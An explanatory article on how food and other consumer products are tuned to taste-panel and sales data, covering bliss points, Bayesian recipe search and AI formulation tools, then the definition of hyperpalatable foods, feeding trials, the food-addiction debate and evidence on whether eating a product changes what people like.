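# Optimizing products on sales data when the product changes what buyers want

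## How products are tuned to what sells

Makers of food, drink and other consumer goods usually make several versions of a product, measure how people respond, keep the version that does best and later adjust it again. Repeatedly changing a product or system according to measured responses to its earlier versions is called closed-loop optimization.

Suppose a snack company asks regular buyers of its salted cracker to compare the current recipe with a saltier one. They prefer the saltier one, the company switches, and sales go up. The buyers may have wanted more salt all along, or a year of eating the original cracker may have gotten them used to salt and shifted their taste toward the saltier recipe. The company cannot tell from the test which explanation is right, because the buyers who took part had already been eating the original.

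Learning that buyers' tastes had changed would not settle much either, because the change may do them no harm. People may also like a product very much without it having changed their tastes.

A preference here is a person's ranking of options, such as one cracker above another. An objective is the quantity an optimizer tries to raise, and the optimizer can be a product team, a computer program or both together. A sales signal is any record of buying that a company uses to score a product, such as first purchases, repeat purchases or market share. A cracker company could choose the average rating in a taste test or packs sold per month as its objective, and the two might lead to different recipes.

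### From ingredient levels to a bliss point

The loop starts with a list of ingredients and a range of amounts for each. In 2004 Cadbury Schweppes, which then owned Dr Pepper, wanted a cherry-vanilla version of the soda and hired Howard Moskowitz, an experimental psychologist who had spent three decades tuning products for food companies. The journalist Moss (2013) describes the project in *The Extraordinary Science of Addictive Junk Food*. Moskowitz's firm varied three components (a cherry flavoring, a vanilla flavoring and the basic Dr Pepper syrup) to make 61 formulas, and ran 3,904 tastings in four cities. Tasters rested five minutes between sips. After each sample they rated how much they liked it, how strong it tasted and how likely they would be to buy it.

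Analysts then fit an equation, called a response surface, to the scores. It predicts liking for every combination of ingredient levels, including those nobody has tasted. Moskowitz had begun with a simpler test. In Retro Report's short film *Bliss Point*, he recalls giving people about eight sugar solutions and asking them to rate each one for sweetness and liking. As the sugar increased, liking rose to a peak, called the "bliss point", and then fell. In a handbook chapter, Moskowitz places the large-scale use of response surfaces between the 1970s and 2000, after he and others had shifted food testing from expert panels toward ordinary consumers.

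A small published case shows the arithmetic. *Development and Optimization of Peanut-Based Beverages*, a study with Malawian consumers, mixed two components in proportions A and B, which add up to 1, and fitted the tasters' scores with this equation:

liking = 5.81A + 5.60B + 7.76AB

A drink made of the first component alone (A = 1, B = 0) scores 5.81, and one made of the second alone scores 5.60. The last term is the gain from mixing, which at half and half is 7.76 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.94 points. Replacing B with 1 − A turns the equation into 5.60 + 7.97A − 7.76A². Its slope, 7.97 − 15.52A, is zero at A = 0.51, where predicted liking peaks at 7.65. The study reports an optimum of A = 0.6, which came from its optimization software. Under the printed equation, that recipe scores 7.59, about 0.06 of a point below the peak.

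Such curves are nearly flat at the top, so companies can choose the cheapest of the recipes that people like about equally. Tasters liked Dr Pepper equally well across a range of syrup levels, so Cadbury could use 1.69 milliliters where it might have used 2. Moskowitz's vice president for research told Moss that this saved millions of dollars.

An average can also hide differences between groups of tasters. Work on Prego spaghetti sauce found that some people wanted it plain, some spicy and some extra chunky, and a single recipe at the average would have suited none of them especially well. Moskowitz calls these "groups of bliss points" and says the approach eventually led to 37 Pregos. A bliss point therefore applies only to one product and one set of tasters, whereas hyperpalatable food is defined by fixed nutrient thresholds. Moskowitz denies that the bliss point makes anyone addicted: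 "It just makes it delicious." The curve can't settle that question, because it shows only how much people like each sample on the day. It could have a steep, high peak even if eating the product changed nobody's taste.

Taste panels are noisy and expensive. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) used more than 21,000 ratings of 215 plant-based foods and found that individual tasters hardly agreed on how closely a product resembled its animal-based original. Their agreement was 0.077 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Averages over a whole panel were much steadier, but a 20-person university panel costs about $2,100 and an outsourced consumer test costs $18,000 to $85,000, so developers can put only a handful of candidates through a panel in each development cycle.

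### Choosing the next recipe to test

When only a few recipes can be tested, the choice of the next one matters a good deal. Bayesian optimization uses every result so far to choose the next recipe, whereas a traditional response-surface study fixes its recipes in advance. Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues at Google tried Bayesian optimization on chocolate chip cookies in 144 experiments, described in *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*.

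The method keeps a statistical model, a Gaussian process, that gives each possible recipe a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. The margin is small near recipes that someone has already baked and wide far from them. For each candidate the program then works out the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the candidate would beat the best score so far, counting a failure to beat it as zero:

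EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − f*)]

Here f(x) is the unknown score of recipe x and f* is the best score yet. Suppose the best cookie so far has scored 6.0. The model predicts 6.2 for a close variant of it, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 5.9 for a much stranger cookie, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.20 for the variant and 0.27 for the strange cookie. The program picks the strange cookie despite its lower predicted score, because it has a fair chance of being much better. The bakers bake it, tasters score it, and the program adds the score to the model and repeats the calculation.

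In Pittsburgh, Google employees rated half-cookies against a control cookie, each eating about 13 experimental halves at a sitting. In Mountain View, California, the cookies were served among the usual lunchtime desserts, and chefs could edit a recipe before baking it. The model's best recipe for Pittsburgh had 262 grams of sugar to 167 grams of flour and a quarter teaspoon of cayenne, while its best for California had 90 grams of sugar and almost no cayenne. Kochanski and colleagues concluded that recipes found this way can suit the people who eat them better than a cookbook author's guess at their taste, though they allowed that different baking procedures and social settings may explain part of the difference between the two recipes.

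The notation f(x) implies that each recipe's score stays fixed during the search. Kochanski and colleagues doubted that this held even over a few days. They decided not to refine an early recipe further because the best amount of sugar might depend on how tired and hungry the tasters were. Their control cookie helped correct for influences such as the weather, which would shift the ratings of all cookies alike, but it could not correct for tasters gradually coming to prefer one kind of cookie to another.

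In a more recent trial, the nonprofit Food Intelligence Lab and the company Proxy Foods wanted a plant-based yogurt with a set level of creaminess, tanginess, consistency and uniformity. According to the Institute of Food Technologists' *Can AI Predict Deliciousness?*, an AI agent chose seven ingredients, and an algorithm then proposed three recipes in each of ten rounds, using a panel's ratings to adjust the next three. It came within 1% of the target in 40 hours, while a food scientist given the same time came within 15%. The lab's engineer declined to generalize from this single comparison. Food Ingredients First reports that the work raised sensory scores for two dairy-free products by 29% and 26% in one week. A set profile gives the search a fixed target that is independent of the tasters' likes and dislikes, unlike an instruction to raise liking.

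### What each signal measures

After launch, checkout scanners record how many packs each shop sold, when and at what price. Loyalty cards link a household's purchases over time. Companies can calculate several scores from these records, and each depends on more than how good the product is.

| Signal | What it records | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated liking | A taster's own rating of a sample | The setting, hunger, the other samples |
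| First purchase | How many people try the product | Advertising, price, packaging, curiosity |
| Repeat purchase | How many come back | Habit, discounts, a lack of alternatives |
| Volume per buyer | How much each buyer takes in a period | Pack size, household size, stocking up |
| Share | The product's part of all sales in its category | Rivals' prices and failures, a shrinking category |

Early in his career, Moskowitz worked at a US Army laboratory that wanted soldiers to finish their rations, and there he saw that liking a food is different from continuing to eat it. Moss reports that soldiers liked flavorful dishes such as turkey tetrazzini at first but soon tired of them. White bread never excited them, but they could eat any amount of it. The tendency of strong, distinct flavors to reduce the desire for more is called sensory-specific satiety. Because of it, a panel that tasted each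 food once would choose the tetrazzini, even though soldiers might well eat more of the bread over a month.

Sales totals also combine first and repeat purchases. Before Cadbury Schweppes hired Moskowitz, it had launched Red Fusion, a bright red offshoot of Dr Pepper. One devoted Dr Pepper drinker tried it out of curiosity and then wrote on a blog, "Disgusting. Gagging. Never again." Her purchase still counted as a sale. Sales of 30,000 packs may mean that 30,000 people each bought one or that 5,000 each bought six, and a company that sees only the total can't tell which. Loyalty-card data would separate the two cases, but it wouldn't show why the 5,000 came back. They might have liked the product from the start or got into the habit of buying it, or the first few packs might have changed what they wanted.

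Stated liking has the advantage of excluding the effects of price and placement, since nobody has to pay for the product or find it on a shelf, but the setting still affects it. *Effects of Cognitive Style and Evaluation Context on Hedonic and Sensory Perception*, a study of six café lattes, notes that companies still rely mostly on sensory booths, which are easy to control but may not reproduce the conditions in which people drink coffee.

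### AI in formulation

Most large food companies now use software for part of this work. According to a report by the consultancy Bright Green Partners, cited in *AI is taking over R&D* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026), about 90% of research leaders in food and drink routinely use AI. The consultancy expects AI and autonomous experimentation to account for nearly 20% of product development time by 2030.

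The best-documented tool belongs to Mondelēz International, the maker of Oreo and Chips Ahoy, which began work on it in 2019. Developers enter the flavor (such as "buttery"), aroma and appearance they want, along with limits on cost and nutrition, and the tool generates recipes. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Oreo maker is using AI to develop new snack flavors*, a developer then makes samples, people taste them and note what they find, and the tool learns from the notes and suggests new recipes. This repeats until the company approves a recipe or drops the project.

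The same article counts more than 70 projects, including adjustments to existing recipes. ConfectioneryNews' *How Mondelēz International is using AI to maximise product innovation* (2025) describes these as 70 newly launched products. That is harder to reconcile with the account of Joe Manton, who leads the company's digital research. About four and a half years into the work, he told Just Food that no product on the shelf was the tool's output alone.

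Published figures for the gain in speed also differ. Fast Company Middle East and ConfectioneryNews both report that the tool is two to five times faster than the older trial and error. A Wall Street Journal reporter who covered the tool said four to five times in Marketplace's *Artificial ingredient* (2025), and NDTV Food, relaying her newspaper's story, applies that figure to the time a recipe takes to reach pilot or production trials. The numbers appear to come from the company, without a baseline that an outsider could check. Two to five is the safer range because it includes the other. A recipe that reaches production trials faster may not reach shops faster by the same factor.

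Kevin Wallenstein, who works on the tool, said in remarks reprinted by Gizmodo that an early version kept proposing cookies very high in baking soda because baking soda is cheap. The tool's objective included low cost, and it did not yet have enough data on taste to offset that. Anyone who bit into one of these cookies would have noticed the problem at once, but tasting would not reveal that a recipe scored well because earlier recipes had shifted the tasters' preferences.

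Other companies match tastes to groups of buyers. In BakeryAndSnacks' *Personalised taste*, Bernard Lahousse, co-founder of the AI company Foodpairing, expects makers to increase the variants of a product from between four and six to 15 or 20, each with its own tested model of the consumers it suits. The ingredients company Cargill found that men like dark, bitter chocolate slightly more than women do. In the same article, Anne Berends, a research director at Cargill, attributes this difference to "the exposure to specific flavours and foods" rather than to sex itself. British and French buyers tend to reject chocolate containing butyric acid, which is common in American chocolate, because it is unfamiliar to them. If Berends is right, a company that fits a flavor to a group is partly fitting it to what that group has been eating, some of which the company may have sold them.

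### How closed the loop is

Food developers rely on two feedback loops that run at very different speeds. The fast one goes from recipe to panel and back. At its quickest it takes days, as in the plant-based dairy trials, which completed ten rounds in a week. The slow one goes from product to sales and back. Alon Chen, who runs the food-data company Tastewise, says in IFT's *Artificial Intelligence Tools Get Smarter* that a traditional development cycle can take 12 to 18 months, and a new product then needs time on the shelf before repeat purchases become informative. Manton told Just Food that consumer tests are expensive, so developers first try recipes on the bench, then on an internal panel, and pay for the larger test only when a recipe has done well in the earlier ones.

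Published accounts of the Mondelēz tool describe it learning from tasters but do not mention it learning from sales. Sales data influence the work through the people who decide which products to develop or revise. Some firms want to combine tasting and sales data. In June 2026, Mondelēz International accepted Attribute Analytics, whose platform connects sensory, consumer and sales data, into its start-up program (Mondelēz International, 2026). In October 2026, Thomas and colleagues still treated closed-loop formulation, in which an AI system takes part in proposing and refining candidates, as a future development.

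The slowness of the outer loop does not protect the company in the cracker example. If anything, it makes the problem harder to see. Buyers have months between versions to get used to the first one, and a tasting session of an hour or so is too short to detect the gradual change in their taste. The panel's scores for the second version then reflect that change, even if the software never receives any sales figures.

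The outer loop can run much faster in clothing. The online retailer Shein orders a new design in batches of 100 to 200 pieces to measure demand, according to SHEIN's *On Demand Fashion* (2024). It then uses demand to help decide whether to retire the design or order more, and to inform its next designs. The company says in *Our On-Demand Business Model* that its signals include how people use its app and website, so it can learn from shoppers before they buy. Suppliers interviewed for Yicai Global's *A Dip Into Shein’s On-Demand Flexible Supply Chain System* described first orders as small as 50 to 80 pieces, deliverable within ten days. One factory, six months into its work for Shein, had seen a single item go from a first order of 100 pieces to more than 300,000. No taste panel reviews the design between the sales signal and the next order, and The Business of Fashion reports that software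 at some retailers can reorder automatically. But shoppers can respond only to the designs they see, so each round of retiring and reordering partly determines what the next round of clicks and purchases can record.

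## Hyperpalatable foods

Food companies publish little of their taste-test data, so outside researchers studying which products people find hard to stop eating must rely mostly on nutrition data. For years they had no agreed definition of a hyperpalatable food. Some studies counted all fast food as highly palatable, including restaurant salads, and others counted only sweets. *Hyper-Palatable Foods* (Fazzino, Rohde and Sullivan, 2019) introduced a numerical definition, under which a food is hyperpalatable if it meets at least one of three rules.

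| Rule | Thresholds | Typical foods |
|---|---|---|
| Fat and sodium | Over 25% of calories from fat, and sodium at least 0.30% of the food's weight | Bacon, hot dogs, pizza |
| Fat and sugar | Over 20% of calories from fat, and over 20% from sugar | Cake, ice cream, brownies |
| Carbohydrate and sodium | Over 40% of calories from carbohydrate, not counting sugar and fiber, and sodium at least 0.20% of weight | Crackers, pretzels, popcorn |

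Sugar here means all sugar, natural or added. Some later papers misstate a threshold. *The prevalence and co-occurrence of emulsifiers, thickeners and stabilizers in food products* (Trømborg, Vik and colleagues, 2025) gives the fat figure in the first rule as 5%. *Nutritional value and environmental aspects of high-protein ultra-processed foods*, a study of German products, gives the carbohydrate figure as 25%. An analysis that actually used these lower figures would label too many foods hyperpalatable.

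### Where the thresholds came from

Fazzino and colleagues screened 2,963 studies and kept 14 that named particular foods as highly palatable. After they removed drinks and duplicates, 75 foods remained. Two of the researchers separately plotted the foods by nutrient content, looked for clusters, and took the lowest values in each cluster as its thresholds. Their thresholds matched for two clusters and differed by no more than three points on one figure in the third. The final thresholds covered 70 of the 75 foods. The other five were jam, gummy bears, licorice, hard candy and fruit snacks, which are sugary but have little fat or salt.

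Fazzino and colleagues set the thresholds without taste tests. They based them on what researchers had already described as palatable, and call them a starting point that others should test and revise. They left drinks out because the amounts of fat and sugar that people like best differ between liquids and solids, so the definition doesn't cover Dr Pepper, even though its syrup level was carefully chosen.

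The team tested the rules on 7,757 foods in a US government database. 86% of fast and fried foods and 85% of sweets and desserts qualified as hyperpalatable. No raw fruit, meat or fish qualified, and the only raw vegetables that did, out of 69, were chives and arugula, which have so few calories that traces of fat and sugar make up a large share of them. A few hamburgers did not qualify because their sodium was just under 0.30%. These results show that the rules agree fairly well with ordinary ideas about which foods are tempting, but not that people eat more of the foods that qualify.

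The rules also classified 62% of the whole database as hyperpalatable, including 80% of the items labeled as reduced in fat or calories. The category is therefore too broad to single out a small group of specially engineered products.

### A biscuit and a pan of carrots

The label on a sweet biscuit might list 480 kcal, 22 g of fat and 35 g of sugar per 100 g. Fat has 9 kcal per gram and sugar has 4, so the fat supplies 198 kcal, or 41% of the total, and the sugar 140 kcal, or 29%. Both shares are above 20%, so the biscuit meets the fat-and-sugar rule. To meet the fat-and-sodium rule as well, it would need 0.30 g of sodium per 100 g, or about 0.75 g of salt.

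The same arithmetic works for home cooking. Suppose someone cooks 200 g of carrots in 10 g of unsalted butter. Using typical nutrient values, the carrots supply about 82 kcal and 9.4 g of sugar, while the butter supplies about 72 kcal and nearly all of the dish's 8.5 g of fat. Fat then accounts for 50% of the calories and sugar for 24%, so the dish is hyperpalatable. Oddly, doubling the butter would make it no longer hyperpalatable, because sugar is measured as a share of calories and the extra fat lowers that share to 17%.

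Sweet vegetables, such as carrots, cooked in fat and similar ingredients made up 39% of the foods that met the fat-and-sugar rule in the US database. When Fazzino and colleagues grouped the database into 478 basic items, such as a chicken leg, 81% had at least one hyperpalatable preparation.

### Ultra-processed and energy-dense foods

"Hyperpalatable" and "ultra-processed" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Ultra-processed food is the last of the four groups in NOVA, a system that sorts foods by the extent and purpose of their processing. Researchers identify it mainly by checking the ingredients list for industrial ingredients and additives that home cooks don't use. A home-cooked dish like the carrots can be hyperpalatable but not ultra-processed, and hard candy can be the reverse.

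Hyperpalatable and ultra-processed foods overlap a good deal in shops. In *Nutrients or processing?*, Dicken, Batterham and Brown (2024) classified 2,665 foods from the database behind Britain's national diet survey and found that 46.8% were hyperpalatable and that 79.8% of those were also ultra-processed. In Norway, Trømborg and colleagues classified 58% of 41,899 products as hyperpalatable, though that figure would be too high if they used the 5% threshold they printed. About 32% of products in their slightly larger full sample contained an emulsifier, thickener or stabilizer, which is a sign of ultra-processing. Even if every product with such an additive were hyperpalatable, more than 9,000 hyperpalatable products would contain none. Some of those could still be ultra-processed for other reasons, so the Norwegian figures do not measure the overlap directly.

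Jun, Knowles and Fazzino (2025), in *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data*, measured how common hyperpalatable foods were in 17 countries. The share of foods that were both hyperpalatable and ultra-processed ranged from 33% in Bulgaria to 50% in the United States. Such percentages depend heavily on which products a database contains. At least 54% of foods were hyperpalatable in every country they examined, including Italy, but an earlier study they cite put the Italian figure at 28.8%.

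A food can be hyperpalatable and still have a low energy density, the number of calories per gram. Almost half of the hyperpalatable foods in the US database had fewer than 2 kcal per gram, which counts as low. The buttered carrots have about 0.7 kcal per gram.

### Fat combined with carbohydrate

The definition uses combinations of nutrients because several experiments suggest that two together can attract people more than either alone. In the best-known experiment, by DiFeliceantonio and colleagues, people of healthy weight bid against a computer for snacks. They offered more for snacks that combined fat and carbohydrate than for snacks made mostly of one or the other, even though they liked the snacks equally well and the calories were the same. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of consuming something, from wanting, the pull to get it, and a bid is closer to a measure of wanting.

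Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, repeated the auction with 60 Americans and confirmed only part of the first trial's result. Participants rated pictures of 36 snacks, each a 120-kcal portion, then came back hungry on another day and bid up to $5 for each snack. The 30 people of healthy weight bid more for combined snacks than for carbohydrate ones, but not reliably more than for fatty ones. Among the 30 people with overweight or obesity, the type of snack made no clear difference to their bids.

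Perszyk and colleagues recruited people who had spent most of the past five years in the United States, because they expected the effect to depend on having eaten American snacks before. If they are right, at least some of a snack's extra appeal is learned.

Animal research separates the effect of mixing fat and carbohydrate from the effect of calories. Hoch, Kreitz and colleagues (2015), in *Fat/carbohydrate ratio but not energy density determines snack food intake*, offered well-fed rats a series of foods for ten minutes at a time, gradually replacing carbohydrate with fat. The rats ate more as the fat increased, up to about 35% fat and 45% carbohydrate, and less after that, although the fattier foods had more calories per gram. The mixture they ate most had almost exactly the same proportions of fat and carbohydrate as potato chips. But potato chips changed activity in 78 areas of the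 rats' brains, while a plain mixture with a similar ratio changed it in only 33, so fat and carbohydrate do not account for all of the chips' effects.

### The inpatient trials

The strongest evidence on how much people eat comes from studies that controlled every meal. In *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019), 20 adults lived in a hospital ward run by the US National Institutes of Health. Each received an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed diet for two weeks, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The meals offered on the two diets were matched for calories, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, sodium and fiber. People ate about 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, while they lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet. They reported no difference in appetite between the diets.

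The diets had matching totals, but their individual foods still differed. For example, fat and sugar can come together in a cookie or separately in nuts and fruit. Hall told CSPI, a US consumer group, that the researchers had dissolved fiber in the ultra-processed diet's drinks, and that without the drinks this diet had more calories per gram. A later analysis of the trial's 1,635 meals, which Dicken and colleagues report, attributed about 45% of the extra intake from solid food to energy density and about 42% to hyperpalatability.

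Critics accept that the trial found a real difference but question how far it applies elsewhere. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* notes that ultra-processed food supplied 81% of the calories in one diet and none in the other, a contrast not found in any real population, and that participants had no break between diets. According to *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, the dishes also differed in ways unrelated to processing. For example, one diet included ravioli and the other baked cod.

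Hall's follow-up trial tried to separate the two suspected causes. Participants spent one week on each of four diets, again matched for the main nutrients. Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, presented interim results for 18 of the planned 36 people. The slides list the differences in intake without labels, so the table below matches them to the planned comparisons in the order given in the trial's registry entry. The differences add up to the overall difference of about 1,000 kcal a day.

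| Diet | Calories from hyperpalatable foods | Energy density without drinks (kcal/g) | Daily intake compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 53% | 0.99 | |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 55% | 1.01 | About 170 kcal more |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense | 56% | 1.90 | About 630 kcal more |
| Ultra-processed, energy-dense and hyperpalatable | 74% | 1.95 | About 200 kcal more |

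Energy density made by far the largest difference. The 200 kcal difference for hyperpalatability had a p-value of 0.07, so a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if hyperpalatability had no effect. This is weak evidence of an effect, and it makes hyperpalatability look less important than the earlier analysis did. The test was also mild, because the comparison only reduced the share of calories from hyperpalatable foods from 74% to 56%, and even the minimally processed diet got more than half its calories from them.

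The participants rated the four diets' meals about equally pleasant while eating very different amounts. Their ratings don't support the account by Nestle (2024), a nutrition scholar who summarized the slides for the public and described hyperpalatable foods as irresistibly delicious. The trial finished in August 2025, according to a copy of its registry entry on Syfrah. That October, Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that his team was still analyzing the data.

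Other trials have found causes of overeating that neither the label nor the ratings would reveal. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* compared two diets, both about 95% ultra-processed, one made of foods people eat quickly and the other of foods they eat slowly. The difference in eating rate had a lasting effect on intake over two weeks. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 young adults found two ultra-processed diets equally palatable but ate an average of 196 kcal a day less on the one with more protein.

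### Is palatability the right word?

The physician David Ludwig thinks the idea of hyperpalatability is mistaken. In *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?* (2026), written after San Francisco sued several food companies over such products, he calls the idea circular because researchers define hyperpalatable foods by nutrient combinations linked to overeating, then attribute the overeating to excessive palatability, which they have not measured. He cites a review that concluded that palatability influences what people eat but not how much. He also asks why home-cooked food with the same nutrients would not have the same effect.

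The charge of circularity is only partly fair to the 2019 definition. Fazzino and colleagues took their thresholds from lists of foods that researchers had called palatable, without using measurements of intake, so a trial can test whether the foods that qualify cause people to eat more. Hall's follow-up tested this and could have found no difference. The definition doesn't claim that only factories can make hyperpalatable food, as the carrots show, so Ludwig's question about home cooking is a good objection only to people who believe that.

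His objection to the name is stronger. Many of the foods that people binge on, such as bread and popcorn, are rather bland, yet they can meet the carbohydrate-and-sodium rule. The army's white bread, which soldiers kept eating although it never excited them, is the same kind of food. Fazzino and colleagues suggested that hyperpalatable foods weaken sensory-specific satiety, so that the appeal of the food fades more slowly during a meal and people stop eating later. This mechanism does not require great pleasure. Jun and colleagues go further and treat hyperpalatability as a matter of wanting, which they regard as distinct from liking and from palatability in the usual sense. On that account, "hyperpalatable" is a misleading label.

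Ludwig's own explanation is that processing makes carbohydrate digest faster. In an experiment he describes, people ate two meals with the same calories, nutrients and sweetness, but the carbohydrate in one digested faster. Four hours after that meal, they had lower blood sugar, felt hungrier and showed more activity in a brain region associated with craving than after the other. This could explain why some people eat again soon after a meal, but it does not readily explain why energy density made such a large difference in Hall's follow-up.

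### Brands that tobacco companies owned

If companies tune recipes toward these combinations, foods might differ depending on who owns the brand. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, tobacco companies owned some of the largest American food makers. Philip Morris owned Kraft and General Foods, and R.J. Reynolds owned Nabisco. In 2023, Fazzino and three co-authors compared foods from tobacco-owned brands between 1988 and 2001 with similar foods from other companies. The tobacco-owned foods were more likely to meet the two rules that involve sodium. By 2018, foods that met these rules were common regardless of who had owned the brand.

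The comparison shows that hyperpalatable recipes were more common at some companies than others, which is hard to explain if they simply follow from making snacks and ready meals. It does not show how the difference arose. The tobacco companies may have changed the recipes, or they may have bought food makers whose products already had this profile because those products sold well. A product's composition also does not show whether anyone intended people to overeat, since a developer who keeps whichever version scores best could arrive at the same recipe without knowing about the thresholds.

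Jun and colleagues report that the availability of hyperpalatable foods in the United States grew by 14% between 1988 and 2018, while that of ultra-processed foods grew by 4%. The cause of this later spread is ambiguous in the same way, since rivals may have copied successful recipes or each may have found similar ones through its own testing.

### The dispute over addiction

Unlike hyperpalatability, which is a property of a food, addiction is a condition of a person, with signs that include craving, consuming more than intended and failing to cut down. Researchers who believe food can be addictive have based a questionnaire, the Yale Food Addiction Scale, on such signs.

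In *The battle over “food addiction”* (2025), the physician Robert Lustig sets out both sides after saying that he sides with those who think some substances in food are addictive. Part of their evidence is that rats binge on sugar, show signs of withdrawal and craving, and become more sensitive to other drugs. Ashley Gearhardt, who helped develop the Yale scale, argues that manufacturers combine refined carbohydrate, fat and salt to deliver a reward stronger than anything in nature. On this view, looking for a single addictive ingredient makes little sense because the combination acts as the drug.

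The opponents reply that a substance addiction requires an addictive substance. NeuroFAST, a European research group, finds no evidence that any particular food, ingredient or additive causes a substance addiction in people, with the possible exception of caffeine. Its members, including Johannes Hebebrand, prefer the term "eating addiction", which treats the problem as one of behavior. Paul Fletcher, a psychiatrist at Cambridge, and his colleagues object that people need food to survive, unlike cocaine. The evidence for withdrawal in humans is also weak, although Lustig considers it adequate and says that proving withdrawal remains a priority.

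The auction experiments give Gearhardt some support, since people bid more for the combined snacks than for carbohydrate snacks they liked equally. But the effect did not appear in people with overweight or obesity, where we would expect it if combinations simply drove overeating. Perszyk and colleagues suggest that years of such a diet may have blunted it. Body weight is also a poor proxy for addiction, because some people with signs of food addiction have a normal weight, as Lustig notes.

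Hyperpalatability could not settle the dispute because it covers different foods. Lustig considers sugar the most likely culprit after caffeine and is especially concerned about soft drinks. The 2019 definition of hyperpalatability excludes soft drinks and misses hard candy, but includes carrots in butter.

A person can also eat too much without being addicted and without any change in taste. In Hall's trials, the same people ate more when served energy-dense, ultra-processed meals than when served the other diet, which could have happened even if their tastes had stayed the same. Jun and colleagues propose that eating hyperpalatable food repeatedly makes people want it more, but a definition based on nutrients can't test that because it contains no information about what the eater wanted before. A salted cracker that meets the carbohydrate-and-sodium rule when a buyer first tries it still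 meets the rule a year later, whether or not the buyer has come to want more salt.

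## Whether eating a product changes what people like

Someone who starts choosing a saltier cracker may have changed in several ways, and researchers measure each one differently. They usually measure liking by asking people to rate a food after tasting it. They measure wanting, the desire to get a food, through ratings or through bids, as in the snack auctions. Taste sensitivity can mean how well a person detects a taste, measured for example by the weakest sugar solution they can tell from water, or how strong a given solution seems to them. Choice is what people take, eat or buy.

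Sales data record only what people choose. Wanting affects choice fairly directly, while liking affects it partly through wanting. Taste sensitivity may hardly show up in sales. *The Association between Sweet Taste Function, Anthropometry, and Dietary Intake in Adults* found no relation between the weakest sweetness people could detect or recognize and what they ate. *Is Sweet Taste Perception Associated with Sweet Food Liking and Intake?* found that young women who perceived glucose solutions as sweeter consumed less sugar and fewer calories, but it compared different women at one point in time, so it can't show whether perception affected diet or diet affected perception.

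### Learning to like a flavor

The simplest way for a product to change people's tastes is mere exposure. People tend to accept a food more readily after encountering it several times. Liem and Russell (2019), in *The Influence of Taste Liking*, treat exposure and familiarity as key reasons why food preferences differ between individuals and between populations.

People can also learn to link a flavor with what happens after they swallow it. As *Why Do You Drink Caffeine?* summarizes the classic experiments, people came to like a new drink more after a few servings if it contained caffeine and they were in caffeine withdrawal when they drank it. The usual explanation is that they came to associate the drink's flavor with relief from their withdrawal symptoms.

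Keast, Swinburn and colleagues (2015), in *Caffeine increases sugar-sweetened beverage consumption in a free-living population*, tested this outside the laboratory. They gave 99 young adults in Melbourne a lemon soda, either without caffeine or with about the concentration found in cola. They asked everyone to drink a 600 ml bottle a day for nine days, then let them drink as much or as little as they liked for 28 days. Over those 28 days, the caffeine group drank an average of 419 ml a day, compared with 273 ml in the other group. The difference was present from the first day of free drinking. A trained panel of 30 could not tell the two sodas apart, which casts doubt on manufacturers' claim that they add caffeine for flavor.

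Liking explains little of the difference in how much soda the two groups drank. The caffeine group rated its soda 6.3 out of 9 and the caffeine-free group 6.0, and the gap did not reliably widen over the trial. People who liked the soda more did not drink more of it. A company that compared sales of the two versions would have chosen the one with caffeine, even though its taste panel would have rated them almost the same.

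Ribeiro, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*, found a similar split between intake and liking when they added calories to yogurt. They gave 52 healthy volunteers two flavors of low-fat yogurt, one with about 100 extra calories from maltodextrin, a bland carbohydrate. Tasters can often detect maltodextrin by its texture, so the team thickened the other yogurt until people picked out the odd sample only 36% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

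The volunteers ate each flavor at home on two days. Afterward, the higher-calorie flavor made up a larger share of the yogurt they ate, but they rated it no more pleasant than before. The shift appeared only in people who had not favored that flavor at the start. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second group of 61 people, some of whom had obesity or had undergone weight-loss surgery. Some earlier experiments of this kind had found small increases in liking, so how much of a flavor people eat can change with or without a change in how much they like it.

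The volunteers also ate more of the low-calorie flavor after the home servings, and both flavors seemed less novel to them. Mere exposure may have caused this, again without changing how pleasant the yogurts seemed.

### Two yogurts a day

Diet might also change how the brain responds to food in general. Mice on a high-fat diet can begin to lose interest in ordinary chow within 24 hours, before they gain any weight. *Habitual daily intake of a sweet and fatty snack modulates reward processing* (Edwin Thanarajah, DiFeliceantonio and colleagues, 2023) looked for a similar effect in 49 people of healthy weight. For eight weeks, 26 of them added two high-fat, high-sugar yogurts a day to their usual diet. The other 23 ate yogurts with the same calories but less fat and sugar and more protein. Before and after the eight weeks, everyone rated how much they liked and wanted four puddings, from fat-free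 to about 16% fat, and four apple juices with different amounts of added sugar.

After eight weeks, the people eating the rich yogurts wanted the fat-free pudding less than before, relative to the other group. Brain scans showed that their response to a milkshake had also increased more than the other group's, in the midbrain when a cue signaled that the milkshake was coming and in the insula, a region that processes taste, when they drank it. Both groups gained about the same small amount of weight, so weight gain does not explain the difference. Edwin Thanarajah and colleagues conclude that such snacks can rewire the brain's reward circuits, and they compare the effect to that of addictive drugs.

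The ratings data support a more modest conclusion. The rich-yogurt group came to want even the fattest pudding less, when they should have wanted it more if the yogurts had given them a taste for fat. Perhaps eating a rich, creamy yogurt twice a day made them tired of rich, creamy desserts, but that would not explain why their desire for the fat-free pudding fell the most.

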